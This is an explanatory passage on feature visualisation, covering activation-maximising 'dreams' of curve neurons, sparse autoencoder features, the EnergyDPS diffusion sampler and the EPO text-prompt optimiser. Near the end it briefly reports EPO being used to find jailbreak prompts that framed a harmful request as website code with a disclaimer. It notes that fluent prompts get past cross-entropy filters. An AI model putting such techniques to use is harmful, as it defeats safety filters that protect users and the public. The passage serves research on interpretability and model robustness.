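To test whether a neuron behaves differently at less extreme activations, they sampled photographs from across the whole activation range of one of the ten neurons. They used the activation before the ReLU, which would have set negative values to zero.

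| Activation before the ReLU | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the dream |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly tilted or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs and some curves tilted by about 45° |
| Strongly negative | Curves tilted by more than 45° |

The gradual change in the table is evidence against a sudden switch to different behaviour between the extremes. To reduce the risk of seeing only what the researchers expected, one of them sorted more than 800 images into similar groups without knowing how strongly the neuron responded to each. His labels corresponded well to different levels of activation, although the neuron also responded to many images in which he had seen no curve.

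To find out why, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight in the neuron's input, then dreamed the resulting combination. Many of these dreams revealed faint curves that the researcher had missed. The same method showed that the neuron was responding to curved edges in photographs of clocks, which are common among the images that activate it most. Someone who saw only those photographs might think that it detects clocks. This check is not fully independent, since it also relies on dreams.

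The evidence is less clear for weak activations. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. Some of it could also come from a second function that appears mainly at low activations, though the faint curves make it less likely that such a function is common.

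Photographs rarely contain isolated curves, so the researchers also drew their own and varied the orientation and radius. The most effective drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and they resembled the dream in orientation and curvature. Colour and brightness had little effect. Drawings of corners activated the neuron when one side lined up with the curve it responds to most, but the activation increased as the researchers rounded the corners off. The neuron therefore responds more strongly to curves than to other shapes with the right orientation.

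A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explains how the network detects curves, based on its weights, and describes artificial curve neurons that the researchers then built by hand. These responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did across a range of sizes and orientations. This is stronger evidence than any collection of dreams, because the weights determine what a neuron does on every image, including those between the extremes.

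These studies avoid the theorems' limits by using more information than the theorems allow, so they do not show that dreams alone would have been enough. Cammarata and colleagues write that nothing can replace looking at a neuron's responses to real images. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using dreams to explore ideas rather than confirm them. The path comparison is not direct evidence against dreams of curve neurons, because it found unusual activity in the early layers for dreams of output units but did not test dreams of units in those layers.

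*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses the same combination of dataset examples, dreams and drawings to study features that sparse autoencoders find in the network's early layers.

Curves are unusually convenient to study because a computer can draw them from a few numbers and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers above the pixels. Even so, the work took months instead of the expected week. Drawing dog faces in which every relevant property varied separately would be much harder.

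Interpretation becomes less certain one layer later. A neuron in mixed4a appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

They also could not explain why the curve neurons' own dreams contain short lines at right angles to the curve. The lines may reflect real objects, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock, or they may be a side effect of how the network detects curves.

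Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, which is another effect that the description of these neurons doesn't account for. The researchers varied only those two properties and expect that an adversarial search over all the pixels would find larger shifts.

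## Dreaming the features of sparse autoencoders

Most neurons are harder to describe than InceptionV1's curve detectors, so researchers increasingly dream the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in a layer's activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) blindly compares SAE features with neurons, using 640 examples from each layer of a vision transformer. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the SAE features easier to interpret in every layer.

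The raters in that study looked at photographs and image patches that strongly activated each feature or neuron. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference with generated images. They made four images for each of 100 neurons and 100 SAE features and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. Of the feature sets, 74% scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of the neuron sets.

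Gradient ascent works on SAE features just as it does on neurons. *SALVE* dreams a "golf ball" feature from a ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes. Circles emerge from the noise first, followed by the dimpled texture of a golf ball. *SALVE* also tests features by editing the classifier's final weights. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero with little effect on other classes. These features are an easy case, however, because the SAE takes its input from the network's last layer. Most classes have their own dominant feature there, so dreaming such a feature is close to dreaming the class.

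In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) dreamed SAE features of a network trained on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons. The neurons were grown from the cells of healthy people and Parkinson's patients. Some dreams resembled mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. The network's three input channels showed stained nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes, so the arrangement of the mitochondria and lysosomes in the dreams is more informative than their presence.

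### A distribution instead of a single image

Zhou and colleagues change the method as well as the target. They describe a feature by a whole distribution of images, q, which should activate the feature strongly but otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

and require the average activation E_q[s(x)] to be at least m. The best distribution has the form

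q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(β s(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(β s(x))]

To see why, compare any other distribution q with this one. Substituting the formula for q_β into the divergence gives

KL(q ‖ q_β) = KL(q ‖ p) − β·E_q[s(x)] + log Z

A divergence is never negative, so if q meets the requirement,

KL(q ‖ p) ≥ β·E_q[s(x)] − log Z ≥ βm − log Z

If β is chosen so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, then q_β reaches this lower limit. Every other distribution that meets the requirement is further from p. Finding β is easy in principle, because the average activation rises steadily with β. (If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, β is 0 and the answer is p itself.)

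Suppose that 90% of natural images do not activate a feature, 9% activate it at 1 and 1% activate it at 2. Keeping only the images that activate it gives an average activation of 1.1. The formula gives the same average when e^β is 11, which multiplies the weight of images at 1 by 11 and images at 2 by 121. After rescaling, 29% of the images have an activation of 0, 32% have 1 and 39% have 2.

The new distribution's divergence from p is 1.51, compared with 2.30 for the selection that keeps only activating images. It also contains almost four times as many of the images that activate the feature most strongly. But nearly a third of its images do not activate the feature at all, because the requirement applies only to the average. Someone shown a few random samples would need to know each image's activation to make sense of them.

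### Objections to dreams and dataset examples

Zhou and colleagues use this framework to criticise both older methods. An ordinary dream with a penalty R(x) of strength λ is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty is therefore a crude stand-in for p, since a rule such as "neighbouring pixels should be similar" captures little about photographs.

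Even with a perfect prior, the most probable image can be unlike almost every sample. For example, if each of the 100 pixels in a picture varies independently around mid-grey according to a normal distribution, the most probable picture is uniformly grey. A typical sample is speckled and lies about 10 standard deviations away from it, and fewer than one in a million samples lie within half that distance. The example shows why the peak of a distribution with many dimensions can be a poor summary of it, although natural images are not independent noise.

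Their objections to dataset examples mostly concern cut-offs. If a researcher keeps every image with an activation above m, and high activations are rare, many of the selected images will be only just above m, so a slightly higher cut-off changes part of the evidence. It also makes the KL divergence of the old selection from the new one infinite, because some images that could be selected before no longer can be. But the divergence is infinite even if only 1% of the selected images drop out and the other 99% stay the same, so this problem is less serious than it sounds.

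Researchers often look at the top four or nine images, which are extreme rather than borderline cases. The more relevant objection from Zhou and colleagues is then that a few extreme images from a finite collection may show only one of the things that activate the feature.

In one example that supports this, they generated images for a single feature at increasing levels of activation. Images at lower levels showed green surfaces and white lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher levels, a tennis ball appeared in every image while the surroundings varied more. From the highest-level images alone, the feature would have looked like a ball detector. This could help explain why people in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments predicted responses so poorly when the photographs were less extreme. This is only one feature, though, and a simple check would be to test whether photographs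 of empty courts activate it moderately.

Images from several levels of activation also contain more information than images from the highest and lowest levels alone. In Geirhos and colleagues' impossibility theorems, a researcher sees only those extremes.

### Two tests in two dimensions

Zhou and colleagues first tested their ideas in a setting where they could calculate everything. Their "images" were points on a plane, grouped in four equal clusters at the corners of a square. The score depended only on a point's direction from the centre. It ranged from 0 towards one corner to 8 towards the opposite corner, with a natural average of 4.

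They compared a cut-off with the new distribution at the same average score. The table gives how far each is from the natural distribution and how far it moved when the required average rose by 0.08. Both are total variation distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Required average | Distance from natural, cut-off | Distance from natural, new | Movement, cut-off | Movement, new |
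|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The new distribution did better throughout, and its advantage in stability was larger at the two higher averages. It stays closer to the natural distribution almost by definition, because it is defined to minimise a related distance.

A second test compared three ways of producing samples: picking the top points from a finite collection, optimising points with a penalty, and using the new sampler. The new sampler stayed closest to the natural distribution, but the comparison favoured it heavily. It used the exact gradient of the natural distribution, which nobody has for photographs. The penalty in the optimisation rewarded points for being higher on the plane, regardless of where the clusters were, whereas real penalties are at least meant to make images look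 natural.

### Steering a diffusion model

For real images, a diffusion model takes the place of p. Such a model has learned to remove noise from photographs, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each step it also predicts the finished image, x̂₀, from the current noisy image xᵢ. The sampler, called EnergyDPS, uses this prediction to steer the process:

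1. Predict the finished image x̂₀.
2. Take the usual denoising step, which leads to a slightly cleaner image x′.
3. Compute the feature's activation on the prediction, s(x̂₀), and its gradient with respect to xᵢ.
4. Add a multiple of this gradient to x′ and continue from there.

The third step computes the gradient as in an ordinary dream, but passes it back through the diffusion model as well as the network under study. The method can use any differentiable feature, and the diffusion model needs no further training.

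Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this process would sample from q_β exactly, but the proof does not cover EnergyDPS, the sampler they use. The ideal version averages exp(β s(x)) over all the finished images that the current noisy one could become. EnergyDPS evaluates the feature only on x̂₀, which is roughly the average of those images. If a noisy image could still become either a ball or a dog, x̂₀ is a blur of the two, and a feature for balls may not respond to it.

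They also turn the steering off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen limit, to prevent extreme values. This is sensible for making pictures, but it is another departure from the formula, which always gives more weight to higher activations.

### Results on DINOv3

The main experiment used a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE variant on one of its middle layers, with 64 features active at each position. They defined a feature's activation on an image as 0.3 times its highest value at any position plus 0.7 times its average value, with negative values set to zero. Including the average reduced repetitive textures.

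They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the feature. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, about 15 to 17, on 100 randomly chosen features that could reach high activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The other columns show, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept.

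| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people, lowest to highest average | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.02–2.77 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.31–2.24 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.31–3.57 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, without knowing which method had produced each image. They disagreed strongly about how much better it was. One rater gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. Their descriptions of the EnergyDPS images were also slightly more alike than those of the other images.

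The quality measures are less informative, because a diffusion model learns to produce images that look like good photographs. On a deeper layer, even the QualiCLIP advantage over MACO disappeared (0.428 against 0.427).

The raters did not see dataset examples, which had been the hardest alternative to beat in the experiments with people, and they did not predict a feature's response to new images. Zhou and colleagues argue that searching a dataset is slow, since scanning ImageNet took 4,252 seconds compared with 96 for an EnergyDPS image. But a single scan can record the activations of every feature at once, so it takes far less time per feature for anyone who studies thousands of them.

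### What comes from the diffusion model?

As with Nguyen and colleagues' generator, a detail in these images may come from the prior and not from the network. The formula shows exactly how this happens. For two images x₁ and x₂,

q_β(x₁)/q_β(x₂) = [p(x₁)/p(x₂)]·exp(β(s(x₁) − s(x₂)))

If both images activate the feature equally, the last factor is 1, and their relative frequency is the same as in nature. Suppose a feature responds to birds and ignores branches, and 90% of natural bird photographs include a branch. Among sampled bird images that activate the feature equally, 90% will also include a branch, however large β is. The samples therefore reproduce the correlation that makes dataset examples ambiguous, whereas an ordinary dream could leave the branch out.

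In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that very different images can activate a feature about equally. They also pulled the image towards a written description of a great white shark. As they strengthened this pull, the content of the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A similar pull towards a reference photograph also replaced the content. They argue from this against methods that bring in text or class labels. The result is also a reason not to trust every detail of their own samples, because whatever the diffusion model tends to add can also appear without lowering the activation.

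Changing the prior while keeping the feature the same would help to show which details come from each. A detail that appears under several unrelated priors is more likely to come from the feature. Zhou and colleagues changed the prior by replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the NRQM score only from 6.78 to 6.74.

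They conclude that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. The small drop also gives reason to doubt the measures. A model that has seen only faces should struggle with many ImageNet features, yet its images still scored higher than MACO's on both measures. Image quality is weak evidence that an image shows the right thing. Asking people to describe the same features from both sets of images would have been a better test.

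Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior may also hide patterns that matter to the network but do not look natural. The faint stripes in Ilyas and colleagues' theory would be one example if the diffusion model removes them as noise. An unconstrained dream or an adversarial search is still the better probe for such patterns.

### Dreaming inside an image generator

In Zhou and colleagues' method, a diffusion model helps explain another network. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, dream features of a diffusion model itself. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on pictures in many artistic styles, and an existing SAE for one of its attention layers.

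Stable Diffusion's denoising network works in the latent space of a VAE, so a search over pixels would have to send its gradient through the VAE as well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found this about ten times slower. They instead optimise the latent vector z and decode it only at the end, which also avoids the checkerboard patterns that the VAE's convolutional layers add to the gradient.

One way the search can fail is by filling z with fine noise, as happens with pixels. The method counters this with the usual random transformations, a frequency filter and, for some targets, smoothing.

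The other failure is specific to latent space. Most entries of z lie between −3 and 3 during training, and the decoder produces glaring, oversaturated colours outside this range. A range penalty discourages such values:

R_range = average of max(0, |z| − 3)²

An entry of 5 contributes 4 to the average, while an entry of 2.9 contributes nothing. This alone would allow a latent vector in which every entry is 2.9, which is just as unusual. A moment penalty therefore keeps the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1:

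R_moment = |mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

For the vector of 2.9s, it equals 2.9 + 1 = 3.9.

In a diffusion model, unlike a classifier, the same feature may respond to different things early and late in the removal of noise. The model was trained with 1,000 time-steps, far too many to dream separately, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski measured how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each time-step and dreamed it at up to three peaks. They also tried adding the amount of noise that the model expects at the chosen time-step, with fresh noise for every step of the search. This helped some features and harmed others, so they dreamed with and without the noise and reported the better result.

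When the search began from random noise, it ended in noise on every target the researchers tested. They therefore started from an image that the diffusion model generated while they amplified the feature inside the model, a procedure known as steering. They then optimised this image for only 100 steps, because 1,000 or more brought the fine noise back.

### A human figure and some unreadable channels

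For SAE feature 10331, the dreams clearly showed a human figure at two of the three time-steps and from different random seeds. The dataset examples were also human figures, in various styles. Steering the feature mostly produced plain grey-blue images, so the figure cannot simply have been left over from the starting image. At the third time-step, the dream stayed as plain as its starting image and its activation reached only 1.8, compared with 3.4 and 6.7 at the other two. The activation was highest at the time-step where the feature was least often active, so dreaming only at the time-step where it was most often active would have missed this response.

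The dreams of the layer's raw channels were much harder to read. Those of channel 1214 showed butterfly-like shapes at one time-step and noise at the other two. Those of channel 25 showed a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The search did activate the channels. Channel 25 reached 14.3, while natural activations were usually between 3 and 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that these channels respond to several unrelated concepts and that the SAE separates such mixtures. Channel 25 is a weak example of this, because its dataset examples were all animals, which form a single concept, even if a broad one.

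The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the SAE. Its features received a steering strength of 500 and a moment penalty, while the channels received a strength of 50 and other penalties. Each group got the settings that suited it best, which is fair for comparing the best results, but the settings may have contributed to the difference. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye and do not report how many SAE features were readable.

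Feature 14 shows how much can depend on these settings. With weak constraints, its dreams had a muddy texture, like a crowd. Either stronger random transformations or the moment penalty made them look like cables. The cable-like dreams are probably better, because the dataset examples also contained cable-like structures. But since this judgment relies on the dataset examples, their agreement with those dreams is not independent confirmation.

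Dreaming was more useful for feature 9984. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, and the dreams helped reveal what they shared. The dreams consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the examples turned out to have a diagonal composition too. Steered images showed no such diagonal. Mirroring the dataset examples would test whether the feature responds to diagonals in this direction. If it does, its activation should drop.

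### Dreams made of text

Activation maximisation depends on changing the input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text does not allow this, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers searching for adversarial text had already worked around the problem with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm from 2023. It uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would help, runs the model on a selection of them and keeps the best.

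In 2024, researchers adapted this technique to dreams in an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). A search for activation alone tends to produce gibberish, the textual equivalent of high-frequency noise. EPO therefore also measures how fluent a text t is by its cross-entropy:

H(t) = −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

P is the probability that the language model gives to each of the n tokens. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy, and a value of 5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 150 per token. The language model therefore acts as its own prior, so a separate generator is unnecessary.

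EPO then searches for texts with a high value of

s(t) − λ·H(t)

for many values of λ at once. Suppose it has found three texts:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Text A scores highest when fluency has little weight, and B scores highest when it has more. C never scores highest, because B is both more activating and more fluent. The Pareto frontier is the set of texts that no other text beats on both measures. EPO returns the whole frontier, so a researcher can see how the dream changes as the fluency prior gets stronger. Image dreams usually show the result for only one prior strength.

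The researchers compared these dreams with the 64 examples that most activated each neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. The dreams activated the neurons more strongly than the examples did at similar levels of fluency. One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded strongly to "f. example", "f.ex." and "i.e", but even more strongly to "example f.ie.", a phrase that the model had probably never seen. The dream suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from fragments of such abbreviations and does not require a real one. Dataset examples were unlikely to reveal this because people do not write the phrase.

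However, a dream that activates a neuron more strongly is not necessarily a better explanation of it. The comparison did not test whether either kind of text helps people predict a neuron's response, and experiments on images give reason for caution. EPO's developers also expected that neurons responding to several unrelated things would remain hard to interpret, and they proposed applying the method to SAE features.

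They soon used the algorithm for attacks as well. When they searched for prompts that would make a chatbot comply with a harmful request, they recognised some of the resulting strategies. One prompt presented the request as part of a website's code and added that the text did not reflect anyone's real views. Fluency helps an attack get through because a company can set a cross-entropy limit that 99.99% of ordinary requests fall below and reject anything above it.

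Li and colleagues' attacks on SAE features come closest to what EPO's developers had proposed, though the attacks altered existing texts. They often changed the features' activations while barely changing the language model's own, and dreams of SAE features in text could have the same weakness. A fluency penalty rules out gibberish, but an unrelated word that activates the feature may still fit into a sentence. Before accepting such a dream as a description of the feature, a researcher would have to check that the feature also responds to other texts with the same meaning.
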